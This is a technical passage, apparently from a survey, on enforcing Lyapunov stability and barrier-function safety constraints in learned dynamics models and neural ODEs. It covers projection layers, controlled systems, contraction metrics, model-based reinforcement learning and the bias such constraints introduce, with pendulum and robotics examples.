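The barrier condition also leaves the model mostly unconstrained. Far inside the safe set, almost any velocity satisfies it, whereas the decrease condition requires the Lyapunov function to decrease at every state except the equilibrium. A point where the gradient of h vanishes causes problems only if it lies on the boundary of the safe set or outside it. At x = 0 in the example, which is inside the set, the slope of h is zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ −1. Every velocity satisfies this, so the layer stays inactive.

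The construction does not assume an equilibrium, so the model may circle or wander inside the safe set forever. However, the projection layer can create an equilibrium. The nominal model above never stops, but the projected model has an equilibrium at x = 1. Because the projected model cannot leave the safe set, it also cannot predict that the real system is about to leave it.

A limit on position alone needs more care. Suppose the pendulum's angle must stay below one radian, so that h = 1 − θ. The gradient of h has no velocity component, and the layer would therefore correct θ̇ and leave the acceleration alone. The model's angle would then change at a rate different from its own angular velocity, which makes no physical sense. The usual remedy, a high-order barrier function, applies the condition twice. Let ψ = ḣ + γ₁h = γ₁(1 − θ) − θ̇. Requiring ψ ≥ 0 caps the speed toward the limit at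 γ₁ times the remaining angle, and requiring ψ̇ ≥ −γ₂ψ keeps ψ nonnegative. Written out, this second requirement is a limit on the acceleration:

θ̈ ≤ γ₁γ₂(1 − θ) − (γ₁ + γ₂)θ̇.

With both constants at 1, a pendulum at θ = 0.8 moving outward at 0.1 is not allowed to accelerate outward. The drawback is a smaller safe set. A pendulum at 0.8 moving outward at 0.5 has ψ = −0.3, so the guarantee does not cover it, even though gravity would turn it back before it reached one radian.

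### Correcting weights instead of velocities

*On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) enforces the barrier condition in neural ODEs, models that predict a trajectory by numerically solving ẋ = f(x), where f is a network. The method corrects the network's weights rather than the velocity. If the last layer multiplies a vector z of hidden activations by a weight matrix W, the velocity is Wz, and the barrier condition ∇hᵀWz ≥ −γh is linear in W. At each solver step, a quadratic program finds the smallest change to selected columns of W, measured by squared distance, that satisfies this linear condition.

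Making the smallest change to the last layer's weights W gives the same correction as the barrier projection. This change is r∇h zᵀ/(‖∇h‖²‖z‖²), and multiplying it by z gives the projection's correction, r∇h/‖∇h‖². Restricting the change to some of the columns gives the same velocity. This explains Xiao and colleagues' observation that the model's error hardly depends on how many weights the program may change (0.441 with 6 weights and 0.442 with 100).

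Hidden layers are harder to constrain because the velocity is nonlinear in their weights. The method lets these weights change during the simulation and limits their rate of change with a second-order barrier condition, which is linear in that rate. A soft Lyapunov condition pulls the weights back toward their trained values. Because the weights become part of the model's state, the velocity it predicts at a given x can depend on the path taken to reach x.

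Those errors come from a test on a two-variable spiral with forbidden areas. A plain neural ODE violated the specification (its lowest h was −0.031) and had an error of 0.510. Correcting the last layer kept h nonnegative but took roughly two to eight times as long to compute. Correcting a hidden layer reduced the error further, to about 0.39, but took even longer. Including the correction in training did not help here. Over 100 trained models, the error averaged 0.55 when training included the correction and 0.44 when it was added afterward.

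Xiao and colleagues also modelled two simulated legged robots with 17 state variables each, using 34 constraints to keep every variable within the range found in the data. The lowest constraint value rose from −1.78 to 0, while the error on one robot, HalfCheetah, barely changed (2.17 without the constraints, 2.13 with them). A safe set of this kind reflects only the range of the data, so if someone pushed the robot harder, it might leave that range and the model could not predict its states there.

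### Imposing stability and safety together

A model that must both settle and stay safe has two halfspaces at each state, and its velocity must lie in both:

minimise ‖v − f̂‖² subject to ∇Vᵀv ≤ −αV and ∇hᵀv ≥ −γh.

Projecting f̂ to satisfy both conditions is a small quadratic program. If correcting f̂ for one violated condition also satisfies the other, that projection is the solution. Otherwise the solution is f̂ − λ₁∇V + λ₂∇h, where two linear equations determine λ₁ and λ₂.

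Sometimes no velocity v satisfies both the decrease condition and the barrier condition. Suppose a robot should reach the origin without entering a disc of radius 1 centred at (3, 0). Let V = x₁² + x₂² and h = (x₁ − 3)² + x₂² − 1, with α = γ = 1. At (5, 0), on the far side of the disc from the origin, V is 25, so the decrease condition requires 10v₁ ≤ −25, a speed of at least 2.5 toward the origin. But h is 3, so the barrier condition requires 4v₁ ≥ −3, a speed of at most 0.75 in that direction.

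The two halfspaces can be disjoint only where ∇V and ∇h point in the same direction. In this example they are disjoint along the entire ray behind the disc. Raising γ to 2 removes the conflict beyond x₁ ≈ 6.6, but h is zero at the edge of the disc, so no value of γ removes it there. Near the ray, a velocity can satisfy both conditions, but only at high speed. At (5, 0.1) the slowest such velocity has a speed of about 58, nearly all of it sideways, and at (5, −0.1) the sideways component points the opposite way.

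A better V cannot fully fix this, because the safe set has a hole. Some trajectories pass the disc on one side and some on the other, so a continuous model must have states between them that do neither and never reach the goal. Liu, Wang and Manchester (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability*, note that under certain conditions one can still certify almost-global stability for such sets, which means convergence from all but a negligible set of starting states.

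Without a hole, the conflict may come from a poor match between V and h. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (2020) proves that if a system is stable and safe, one smooth Lyapunov function certifies both properties, though the proof does not construct it. *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2025) adds that a strictly compatible pair of V and h exists exactly when a single such function does. If none exists, every pair conflicts somewhere. One way to avoid a mismatch in a learned model is to set h = c − V. The decrease condition then implies the barrier condition inside the safe set, which leaves only one halfspace. But the safe set must then be a sublevel set of V, so the designer cannot choose its shape freely.

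The other option is to relax one of the conditions. Salehi and colleagues keep the barrier condition strict and add a slack variable δ to the stability condition, with a penalty on δ². In the disc example, a robot that starts on the ray and heads for the origin would slow down and stop against the disc at (4, 0), so it would stay safe but not reach its goal. *Learning Complex Motion Plans using Neural ODEs with Safety and Stability Guarantees* (Nawaz, Li and colleagues, 2023) solves a quadratic program with both kinds of condition while the robot moves. Critics object that conflicts between the two conditions force this method to compromise.

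### Hard constructions without a projection

Liu and colleagues avoid the conflict by changing coordinates. They train an invertible network g that maps the safe set onto a unit ball and let the state move in a straight line there, ż = λ(z* − z), where z* is the image of the goal. A ball is convex, so the line between any two of its points stays inside. The barrier function is h(x) = 1 − ‖g(x)‖². In the ball,

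ḣ = 2λ(‖z‖² − zᵀz*) = −2λh + 2λ(1 − zᵀz*) ≥ −2λh,

because zᵀz* is at most 1. This is the barrier condition with γ = 2λ, and it holds for every goal in the set. In a two-dimensional corridor, a model trained with one goal also steered safely to a new one without retraining.

This construction suits planning better than prediction. Near the goal, every such model approaches at the same rate λ from every direction, whatever g is, so it cannot reproduce the swinging of a damped pendulum. The safe set is also learned, here from 2,500 safe and 2,500 unsafe sample points, and the theorem covers the set that g maps onto the ball, which may differ from the true safe set.

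Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, take the barrier from the model's own energy. Their dynamics are ẋ = [J(x) − R(x)]∇H(x) + G(x)u, which is Cheng and colleagues' form with an input u added. H may have several wells, but it grows without limit far from the origin, so its sublevel sets are bounded. Around a minimum x* the barrier function is h = ε − (H(x) − H(x*)), and

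ḣ = ∇HᵀR∇H − ∇HᵀGu.

Without input, h never falls. With input, the set stays invariant as long as ‖u‖ does not exceed the smallest value of ∇HᵀR∇H/‖Gᵀ∇H‖ on the set's boundary, which still has to be computed after training. On the Duffing oscillator, which has two resting positions, Betteti and colleagues report a normalised tolerance of 0.4, compared with 0.0005 for an earlier energy-based model, and an error of 0.048, compared with 0.254. But the learned energy determines which sets are available. The designer has to look for one that contains no forbidden states, and there may be none of useful size.

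### Trained certificates and S²-NNDS

Most attempts to train a certificate together with the dynamics are in learning from demonstration. A person guides a robot arm or draws a shape, and the robot follows the velocities that the learned model supplies. The model here is a plan rather than a prediction about the world, so the constraint is meant to move it away from the data near an obstacle.

Salehi and colleagues impose the barrier and stability conditions as constraints during training. They use an extreme learning machine, a network with fixed random hidden weights in which only the output weights are trained. Velocity is therefore linear in the trained weights, so one quadratic program can fit the data while enforcing both conditions at sampled states. To cover the states between samples, they tighten each condition by a margin proportional to the sample spacing τ. If ḣ + γh changes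 by at most L per unit of distance and every state lies within τ/2 of a sample, a margin of Lτ/2 is enough.

The experiments did not meet that requirement. They set τ to 10⁻⁹, which requires a grid of about 10¹⁸ states per unit of area, but used only 1,000 random states. The evidence for safety is therefore empirical. Models fitted with only the stability condition left the prescribed ellipse or circle from some starting states, while models fitted with both conditions stayed inside. For each of five handwriting shapes, 89% to 94% of 100 noisy runs ended within the predicted distance of the target.

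*FI-ODE* (2022) trains the model to satisfy the barrier condition on the boundary of the set that should be invariant, then verifies that the condition holds everywhere on that boundary, including between the training samples.

*Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (Binny, Anand and colleagues, 2025) gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Its system, S²-NNDS, has separate networks for the dynamics, V and the barrier function. The barrier function has the opposite sign, so negative values are safe. The training loss is the error on the demonstrations plus penalties for violating the certificate conditions. Training then samples new states, adds any that violate a condition to the training set, and repeats until no sampled state violates one.

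The last step is split conformal prediction, a statistical test on fresh data. It draws independent random states from the workspace and gives each a score, the largest amount by which it violates any of five conditions, two for stability and three for safety. If a sufficiently high quantile of the scores is at or below zero, then with confidence 1 − β, a new random state satisfies all five conditions with probability at least 1 − ε. Binny and colleagues required both 1 − β and 1 − ε to be at least 99%. In the simplest case, where none of the N sampled states violates a condition, the test requires (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, so 459 samples are enough regardless of the number of state variables.

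The 99% refers to states drawn at random from the workspace, not to the probability that a trajectory stays safe. A trajectory passes through a continuum of states, and the barrier proof requires the condition to hold at every boundary state the trajectory might reach. In the two-dimensional tests, the workspace is a square of side 2, so 1% of its area could form a strip 0.02 wide across the whole square. If the violations lay along the edge of an obstacle, many trajectories could cross there. The confidence level means that if a model's true violation rate exceeds 1%, at most one in a hundred random sets of test states would pass it.

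Binny and colleagues compared S²-NNDS with ABC-DS, which fits polynomial dynamics and certificates. They used eight shapes from the LASA handwriting dataset, each with five demonstrations and an added obstacle. S²-NNDS had the lower mean squared error on four of the six shapes for which ABC-DS gave a result. Its error was 0.008 against 0.027 in the best case and 0.084 against 0.020 in the worst. ABC-DS gave no satisfactory result on the other two shapes, where the demonstrations were unsafe. ABC-DS was at a disadvantage because its solver needed elliptical approximations of the obstacles and kept stopping at its iteration limit. On four obstacle layouts from the ABC-DS paper, each method had the lower error twice, and S²-NNDS certified the larger safe area in three. A Franka robot arm also drew the learned shapes.

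ABC-DS guarantees global stability, while S²-NNDS gives a statistical guarantee of local stability, with an unknown region of attraction. A later paper by a team that includes two of the S²-NNDS researchers, *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026), replaces learned certificates with a separate controller that overrides the learned motion when it becomes unsafe.

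## How does the construction work when the system has control inputs?

A projection layer corrects one velocity at each state. If the pendulum has a motor at its pivot, the model ẋ = f(x, u) predicts a different velocity for each torque u, so the designer must choose which of those velocities the certificate constrains.

### Why not constrain every input?

The direct extension would require ∇V(x)ᵀf(x, u) ≤ −αV(x) for every state and every input. The model would then settle at the origin whatever the motor did, and few controlled systems behave that way. For example, a constant torque of 0.5 holds the pendulum at 30° from vertical, where ẋ₂ = −sin x₁ − x₂ + u is zero, but the condition allows rest only at the origin. Without a torque limit, no V satisfies the condition, because V̇ contains the term u ∂V/∂x₂, which some choice of u can make arbitrarily large unless ∂V/∂x₂ is zero. V would then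 depend on the angle alone and would rise as the pendulum swung outward from the bottom, which violates the condition.

A weaker property can hold for every input. A system is input-to-state stable if, in the definition that *ControlSynth Neural ODEs* (2024) uses,

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(sup‖u‖),

where β fades with time and γ grows with the largest input. The system ẋ = −x + u qualifies, with the bound |x(0)|e^(−t) + sup|u|. *Adaptive Stability-Constrained Neural Differential Equations for Controlled Dynamical Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2026) aims for the incremental version, which bounds the distance between two trajectories. But setting u = 0 in the definition shows that an input-to-state stable system must settle by itself. An inverted pendulum does not, and it is exactly the kind of system that needs a controller.

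### Training a controller inside the model

Min, Richards and Azizan (2023), in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, impose the decrease condition for one input per state, the one that a learned controller u*(x) would choose. Their method, CoILS, trains a nominal model f̂(x, u), the controller and V together. The model is

f*(x, u) = f̂(x, u) − ∇V(x) · ReLU(∇V(x)ᵀf̂(x, u*(x)) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖².

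The construction is Manek and Kolter's projection, with the violation measured at the controller's input u*(x). Substituting u = u*(x) into the model gives V̇ ≤ −αV, so the controller stabilises the model even before training. The training data are triples of state, input and velocity, and they can be collected without using that controller.

The controller is u*(x) = u_lim tanh(g_u(x)), where g_u is an ordinary network. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the control input stays within the motor's limits of ±u_lim. The nominal model is g_f(x, u) − g_f(0, u*(0)), which makes the origin an equilibrium under the controller. The subtracted term uses u*(0) rather than 0 because some systems need a nonzero input to stay at the origin.

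V has Manek and Kolter's form, except that an unconstrained network replaces the convex one. This allows more shapes but also permits stray critical points, so CoILS replaces the correction's denominator with max(‖∇V‖², 0.001). Where the squared gradient is smaller than 0.001, the layer makes only part of the correction, and at a critical point it makes none. Min and colleagues argue correctly that a trained model satisfying the decrease condition cannot have a stray critical point, but this does not show that a trained model satisfies the condition. They found no stray critical points in most of the networks they examined. The 0.001 minimum also weakens the correction within about 0.03 of the origin, where V consists only of its quadratic term 0.5‖x‖². Their exponential stability theorem assumes the exact formula, without this minimum.

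The training loss is

(1/N) Σ k(uᵢ, u*(xᵢ)) ‖ẋᵢ − f*(xᵢ, uᵢ)‖², with k(u, u′) = 1 + exp(−β‖u − u′‖²).

A data point whose input matches the controller's choice therefore counts twice as much as one far from it. With the paper's setting of β = 5/u_lim and u_lim = 5, the weight falls to 1.37 at a distance of 1 and 1.02 at a distance of 2. The weighting makes the model more accurate along the trajectories the controller will produce. It also pushes the controller away from inputs where the model predicts badly.

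### One correction for all inputs

The correction in the formula for f* depends only on x, so certifying the model at u*(x) shifts its predictions for every input at that state by the same amount.

For the unstable system ẋ = x + u, with V = x² and α = 1, the decrease condition allows a velocity of at most −0.5 at x = 1. If the nominal model is exact and the half-trained controller outputs −1 there, the nominal velocity is 0, so the layer subtracts 0.5. It subtracts the same amount for every other input, so at u = 0 the model predicts a velocity of 0.5 when the real one is 1. The model still predicts the difference between any two inputs correctly, but it adds a force toward the origin that the real system doesn't have.

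This error also trains the controller. The model's predictions don't match data recorded with the motor off, and gradient descent can reduce the mismatch by moving u*(1) from −1 to −1.5, where the correction vanishes. After that, the projection provides no further training signal for the controller, and the loss has no term for speed or control effort. Min and colleagues leave control performance to future work.

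If the motor is too weak, the imaginary force remains in the model. With |u| ≤ 1, the lowest velocity the controller can achieve at x = 2 is 1, but the condition requires −1. The layer must then subtract at least 2 from an exact nominal model, whatever the input. A very flexible nominal network could confine the error to inputs near u*(x) by changing sharply there, but the model would then be wrong at the inputs the controller uses. The weighting k discourages this but does not prevent it.

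### Three control problems

Min and colleagues tested CoILS on three simulated systems, each with two state variables and one input. They trained each model on 100,000 triples drawn uniformly over the permitted states and inputs, about as many as a grid with 46 points along each axis. Data with this coverage is easy to collect in simulation but would be hard to collect on a physical machine that can fall over.

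The Van der Pol oscillator, z̈ = u − z + (1 − z²)ż, had states within ±1.3 and inputs within ±5. Its origin is unstable without control, because the +ż term acts as negative friction near the origin and makes small motions grow. The paper calls the origin stable, so the controller had a harder task than the paper describes, but it still brought the true system to rest.

For an inverted pendulum with angle and angular velocity within ±4, the controller again stabilised both the model and the true system, but the two approached the upright position at visibly different rates. Min and colleagues attribute this to model errors where the angular velocity is near zero. They suggest building into the model the fact that angular velocity is the derivative of angle. The motor's limit of 5 was nearly seven times the largest torque that gravity exerts on this pendulum, so the experiment provides little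 evidence of how the controller would perform with a weak motor.

The third problem was to keep a bicycle on a circle of radius 1 at a constant speed of 6. The state consists of the distance and angle errors, each within ±0.8. The steering angle u enters the dynamics nonlinearly, through tan u. Staying on the circle requires steering at 45°, so u*(0), the input at equilibrium, must be nonzero. The learned controller drove both errors to zero in the model and in the true system.

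The evidence for each problem is a set of phase portraits and five trajectories from random starts. The paper gives no table of errors and compares CoILS with no other method, so the experiments do not show whether it works better than fitting an ordinary model and then designing a controller for it. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) takes roughly the latter approach. It identifies the system, then trains a controller and a Lyapunov function for the identified model and formally verifies them.

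The CoILS guarantee covers the learned model under the learned controller. A further theorem extends it to the true system if the data are dense enough and the model is accurate enough.

### When the effect of the input is known

Kashima and colleagues had built a similar model a year earlier for systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the designer knows g but not the drift f. In a robot, for example, g might follow from the position and strength of the motors. They correct only the drift:

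f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) · ReLU(∇V(x)ᵀ(f̂(x) + g(x)u*(x)) + W(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖².

W is a positive function that the designer chooses, and W = αV gives exponential convergence. Because V is built from a convex network, it has no critical points other than its minimum, and the controller stabilises the model whatever the weights, provided f̂ and u* are zero at the origin. Since g is known, the training data can all come from the system with its motor off. Kashima and colleagues also show how to choose W so that the controller limits the effect of outside disturbances.

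The test system was another Van der Pol oscillator. With no input, it has a stable limit cycle, and the learned drift, fitted to 10,000 points, preserved that cycle. Manek and Kolter's layer would have removed the cycle because it requires the uncontrolled model to converge to an equilibrium. Requiring only that some controller can stabilise the model assumes much less about the real system.

The learned controller stabilised the true oscillator in simulation, but the sufficient condition for proving this failed at 13 of the 10,000 points. Kashima and colleagues report that the condition held after they retuned ε and W. The new controller used much larger inputs, which they attribute partly to the condition being conservative.

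If the designer also knows the drift f(x), there is no reason to distort it. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (Pauli and Barreau, 2026) uses the projected system only as a training target. The method computes the true closed-loop velocity f(x) + g(x)u(x), projects it, and trains the controller and V to shrink the distance e(x) between the true and projected velocities. A linear controller handles the neighbourhood of the origin. Outside that neighbourhood, the true closed loop is stable if e(x) < ω(x) everywhere, where ω(x) is the speed downhill on V that the projection requires.

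The condition e < ω has to be verified after training. Here n is the uphill direction of V and e = max(0, nᵀẋ + ω), so e < ω exactly when nᵀẋ < 0, which means that V is falling. Verifying the condition is therefore the same as checking any proposed Lyapunov function, and just as hard computationally. Pauli and Barreau's guarantee no longer holds for every setting of the weights, but it applies to the real closed loop, for a system whose equations they already have.

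### Contraction conditions at sampled states

A drone flying a figure of eight must track a moving reference, and a Lyapunov function for a single resting point doesn't help with that. In *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization*, Singh, Richards and colleagues (2019) seek a model whose every trajectory can be tracked by some feedback controller with exponentially shrinking error.

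The certificate is a control contraction metric, a positive definite matrix M(x) that assigns the squared length δᵀM(x)δ to a small displacement δ between neighbouring trajectories. There must be a feedback law that makes all these lengths shrink at a fixed rate. Feedback can shrink any displacement whose length the input affects, so the condition restricts the model only in the remaining directions, where the length must shrink without feedback. The system ẋ = x + u with unlimited input has no such directions, so the condition does not restrict it.

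Singh and colleagues impose the condition at a finite set of states rather than everywhere. They warn that if the real system is not stabilisable everywhere, a full constraint may have "adverse bias effects on the learned dynamics model". Checking the condition doesn't require measured velocities, so the set can include states the robot never visited. The algorithm alternates between fitting the dynamics with the metric fixed and fitting the metric with the dynamics fixed, because the condition is convex in each separately but not in both together. The model is a linear combination of random features rather than a neural network.

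They tested the method on a simulated drone confined to a vertical plane, with six state variables and two motors, which satisfies the contraction condition. They trained three models with identical features on datasets of 100 to 1,000 points. One had almost no regularisation, one had an ordinary ridge penalty, and one had the contraction condition imposed at 2,426 states. For each model, they planned flights from 120 starting states to a hover and tracked them with the same type of controller. With 100 points, many flights planned with the first two models became unstable, while the drone tracked every flight planned with the contraction model. The contraction model also had the lowest tracking errors at every dataset size.

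The unregularised model predicted fresh data best. With 100 points, its average error was 0.072, against 0.380 for the ridge model and 0.342 for the contraction model. With 1,000 points, the errors were 0.056, 0.146 and 0.138, and the unregularised model still produced unstable flights. The fresh data came from the same kind of demonstration as the training data, but a planner can choose states that no demonstration covers, so the failures that matter may not show up in prediction error on such data. However, the ridge penalty was fixed, and Singh and colleagues examined how it affected prediction error but not whether another value would have produced better flights.

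The models were also tested on a real quadrotor, for which nobody knew whether the condition held. With a ridge model trained on 150 points, the quadrotor lost control about 14 seconds into a figure of eight and crashed. With the contraction model, it grazed the ground once but completed the 30 seconds. Up to the time of the crash, the root-mean-square position error was 0.21 m with the contraction model and 0.43 m with the ridge model. With 1,000 training points, the contraction model no longer had an advantage (0.165 m against 0.148 m for ridge). The constraint also slightly reduced the contraction model's accuracy on the flight data, where its prediction error rose from about 4.56 to 4.73 as training removed violations.

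The finished models still violated the condition at some new states, up to 1% in simulation and about 0.1% in the flight data. The method therefore doesn't strictly guarantee anything about the model or the drone. The evidence for it comes from the flights, which support it mainly when data are scarce.

### Learning a model, a barrier and a policy together

In reinforcement learning the controller, called a policy, also has to earn a reward, and it collects its own data as it improves. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, train a policy, a model of a noisy environment and a barrier function in one loop. Their barrier B is nonnegative, at least 1 on every unsafe state, at most η on every starting state, and must not rise on average:

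E[B(s_{t+1}) | s_t] ≤ B(s_t).

If a nonnegative quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. So the probability of ever entering the unsafe set is at most η.

Each round fits the model to trajectories from the real environment and then uses it to simulate new ones, from which the reward and the barrier loss are computed. Because the model is differentiable, the barrier loss has a gradient with respect to the policy, which the real environment could not provide. The model can also simulate the next step many times from the same intermediate state, which is necessary for estimating the average next value of B.

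Wang and colleagues include the barrier conditions as terms in a loss, despite the word "hard" in their paper's title. The loss sums the average change in the barrier function B over the sampled states without clipping negative changes, so a fall at one state can offset a rise at another. They observed that B sometimes rose along trajectories. Their theorem about the model assumes that B satisfies every condition exactly, and extending it to the real environment requires unlimited data covering the whole state space. For finite data, they measure the largest gap Δ between real and simulated trajectories, enlarge the unsafe set by Δ, retrain the barrier and report a lower bound on safety computed from samples.

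Wang and colleagues compared their method with PPO-L and FOCOPS, which learn without a model and limit the expected penalty for safety violations. The table gives the percentage of 500 simulated runs that stayed safe, averaged over five trainings. It also gives the lower bound they computed for their own policy.

| Task | Soft barrier | PPO-L | FOCOPS | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 99.9 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 97.6 |
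| Cart and pole | 100 | 89.3 | 84.2 | 86.6 |
| Rocket landing | 100 | 96.4 | 100 | 89.9 |
| Drone | 100 | 100 | 91 | 93.2 |

FOCOPS earned more reward on the cart and the drone. The rocket and the drone each have 13 state variables, which is many for work of this kind, but every run started from a very small region (for the rocket, within 0.1 of one position). Neither competitor learns a model, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of the barrier from that of the model. None of the bounds applies during policy training.

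*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) learns a model of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u and uses a control barrier function to make the policy safe. For such a model, the barrier condition ∇hᵀ(f + gu) ≥ −γh is linear in u. A controller can therefore make the smallest correction to the action that satisfies the condition, just as a projection layer corrects a velocity, without constraining how the model fits the data. Errors in the model then cause errors in the safety constraint. The method estimates their size with adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts an error margin as new observations arrive. This technique ordinarily controls how often errors exceed the margin over a long run, so a single step can still be unsafe.

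## When does the constraint force the model away from the truth?

A built-in certificate does not reduce accuracy at states where the real system satisfies it. Where the real system violates it, the smallest error any certified model can make is the distance the projection layer would have to move the true dynamics to satisfy the certificate.

### The least possible error

Fix a Lyapunov function V and a rate α. Let f be the true dynamics and let g be any model that satisfies the decrease condition, however its designer built or trained it. The projection layer makes the smallest change that brings a velocity into line with the condition. At any state away from the origin, g(x) must therefore differ from f(x) by at least the correction that the layer would make to f(x):

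‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≥ ReLU(∇V(x)ᵀf(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖.

If the nominal model is exact, the projected model's error equals the lower bound, so that bound cannot be improved. Harting and colleagues give a matching upper bound on the projected model's error, which is the nominal model's error plus the length of the correction.

The lower bound on the model's error is zero at every state if and only if V certifies the real system at rate α. For the damped pendulum, V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² certifies small swings at α = 0.5. At the upright position, (π, 0), the true velocity is zero and the bound is αV/‖∇V‖ ≈ 0.75, so every model that this V certifies must predict a speed of at least 0.75 there.

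The same argument for a barrier function gives a least error of ReLU(−∇hᵀf − γh)/‖∇h‖. The designer usually fixes h in advance, so training cannot reduce this error. When V is learned, however, training can lower the bound. For any given V, a flexible enough nominal network can bring the model's error down to the bound at each recorded state, so joint training in effect searches for a V that makes the bound small at those states. The bound elsewhere does not affect the loss.

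The search fails if no available V suits the data. The real system may lack the property, α may be too large, or the network that represents V may be unable to express the right function. (The training objective can also bias a model for which a suitable V exists.)

### The property is false

The system ẋ = −x + x³ has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. It converges to 0 from any state between −1 and 1 and diverges from any state outside that range. At x = 1.5 it moves outward at a speed of 1.875. Because the state is one-dimensional, a trajectory that starts above 1.5 must pass through 1.5 to reach 0. A model that converges to 0 from every starting state must therefore move inward at x = 1.5, so its error there exceeds 1.875 for every choice of V. With V = x² and α = 1, the model must move inward at a speed of at least 0.75, which makes the error at least 2.625.

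Suppose the data cover the interval from −1.5 to 1.5 evenly. The best globally stable model matches the system between −1 and 1 and moves inward as slowly as possible outside that interval, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.301. A model that predicts no motion has an error of 0.352, so the constraint rules out most of the improvement over this that an unconstrained network could make.

If all the data instead lie between −0.9 and 0.9, a globally stable model can fit them perfectly, but it will also predict that the system returns to equilibrium from 1.5. The perfect fit is possible because the function V = x²/(1 − x²) is convex on (−1, 1) and falls at exactly the rate α = 2 along the true trajectories there. Beyond ±0.9, V can be replaced by an extension that makes it a convex function on the whole line.

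This V grows without limit as x approaches 1, and Harting and colleagues explain why something similar happens in higher dimensions. A trajectory that starts on the boundary of the region of attraction stays on the boundary. If a level set of V follows the boundary, V is constant along the trajectory, so ∇Vᵀf = 0 and the least error is αV/‖∇V‖, which is small only if V is very steep.

How much error a false property causes depends on how far the real system is from having it. Harting and colleagues fitted Manek and Kolter's globally stable model to a Van der Pol oscillator run backward in time, which comes to rest only if it starts inside a closed curve. The model had large errors even where there was enough data to expect accuracy, and its trajectories cut sharply across the curve. They also fitted it to a model of two connected electrical machines, which has a limited region of attraction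 too. It was accurate there, because a small change to the vector field is enough to make that system globally stable. The pendulum is similar, in that a slight push at the upright position removes the exception, provided V is steep enough there for a slight push to suffice.

### The required rate is too fast

The system ẋ = −0.1x is globally stable and has a time constant of 10, meaning that x falls by a factor of e every 10 time units. Suppose the designer chooses α = 1 and a V that lies between the bowls εx² and Mx². The convergence bound then becomes

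|x(t)| ≤ √(M/ε) |x(0)| e^(−t/2),

so over the long run the model's time constant is at most 2. With V = x², the slowest model allowed is ẋ = −0.5x, and its error is 0.4|x|. The real system takes 46 time units to fall to 1% of its starting value, while this model takes 9. The guarantee of convergence is correct, but a controller designed with this model would expect friction that does not exist.

The two bowls give α its meaning. If V certifies a system at rate α, then Vᵖ certifies it at rate pα, because ∇(Vᵖ)ᵀf = pVᵖ⁻¹∇Vᵀf ≤ −pαVᵖ. For example, x² certifies the slow system at α = 0.2, and its fifth power, x¹⁰, certifies it at α = 1. But x¹⁰ is too flat near the origin to stay above εx², so the architecture excludes it.

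V can still imitate x¹⁰ over a limited range. V allows the true velocity everywhere between a and b only if it grows by a factor of at least (b/a)¹⁰ from a to b. The bowls limit this growth to a factor of at most (M/ε)(b/a)². Hence (b/a)⁸ ≤ M/ε, and when M/ε = 100, b can be at most about 1.8 times a. Bias is therefore unavoidable for data recorded between 0.1 and 1, but might be absent for data recorded between 1 and 1.7.

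If the slowest-decaying small disturbances of the real system shrink like e^(−λt), α should not exceed 2λ. For the pendulum with all its constants set to one, λ is 0.5, so the limit is α = 1. With a friction coefficient of 0.01, the limit falls to 0.01. For some stable systems, no positive α is small enough. The system ẋ = −x³ converges to 0 from everywhere, but more slowly than any exponential. At x = 0.1 its speed is 0.001, whereas the constraint with V = x² and α = 1 requires a speed of at least 0.05. Reducing α shrinks the region where the model is too fast but does not eliminate it.

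### The certificate class is too narrow

A real system can be stable at the required rate and still have no certificate of the form the designer chose. The most common restriction on that form is convexity, which Manek and Kolter relax with their optional warp.

*On continuation and convex Lyapunov functions* (Jongeneel and Schwan, 2023) gives a simple test that can rule out a convex Lyapunov function for a system. A convex V with its minimum at the origin satisfies ∇V(x)ᵀx ≥ V(x) > 0, so moving straight away from the origin always increases it. If the true velocity points straight outward at even one state, f(x) = λx with λ ≥ 0, then ∇Vᵀf ≥ 0 there and V does not decrease, so the system has no convex Lyapunov function.

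Globally stable systems can have such states. The example that Jongeneel and Schwan construct is a slow inward spiral in the plane with a narrow jet added near the point p = (0.5, 0.5):

ẋ₁ = −0.1x₁ + x₂ + J(x),  ẋ₂ = −x₁ − 0.1x₂ + J(x),

where J(x) = 10e^(−100‖x − p‖²), apart from a tiny constant that keeps the origin at rest. The jet throws passing trajectories outward, and they then spiral back in. A numerical analysis indicated that the origin stays globally stable until the jet's strength rises from 10 to about 11.28, at which point a closed orbit appears.

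At the state (0.51, 0.45), the velocity is about (8.1, 7.2), which is 15.9 times the position vector and so points directly away from the origin. With V = ‖x‖² and α = 1, the smallest possible error at this state is 11.2, slightly more than the true speed of 10.8. Another convex V could reduce the error if its gradient were almost perpendicular to the velocity, but no convex V could reduce it to zero. A larger input-convex network has the same limit because it still represents only convex functions. The form ‖Ψ(x)‖² used by Zhong and colleagues, with Ψ invertible, does not have this limit.

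The polynomial system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ passes Jongeneel and Schwan's test because it never moves straight outward, but the test does not settle whether a convex Lyapunov function exists. The system has no polynomial Lyapunov function, though the non-convex function V = log(1 + x₁²) + x₂² certifies its global stability.

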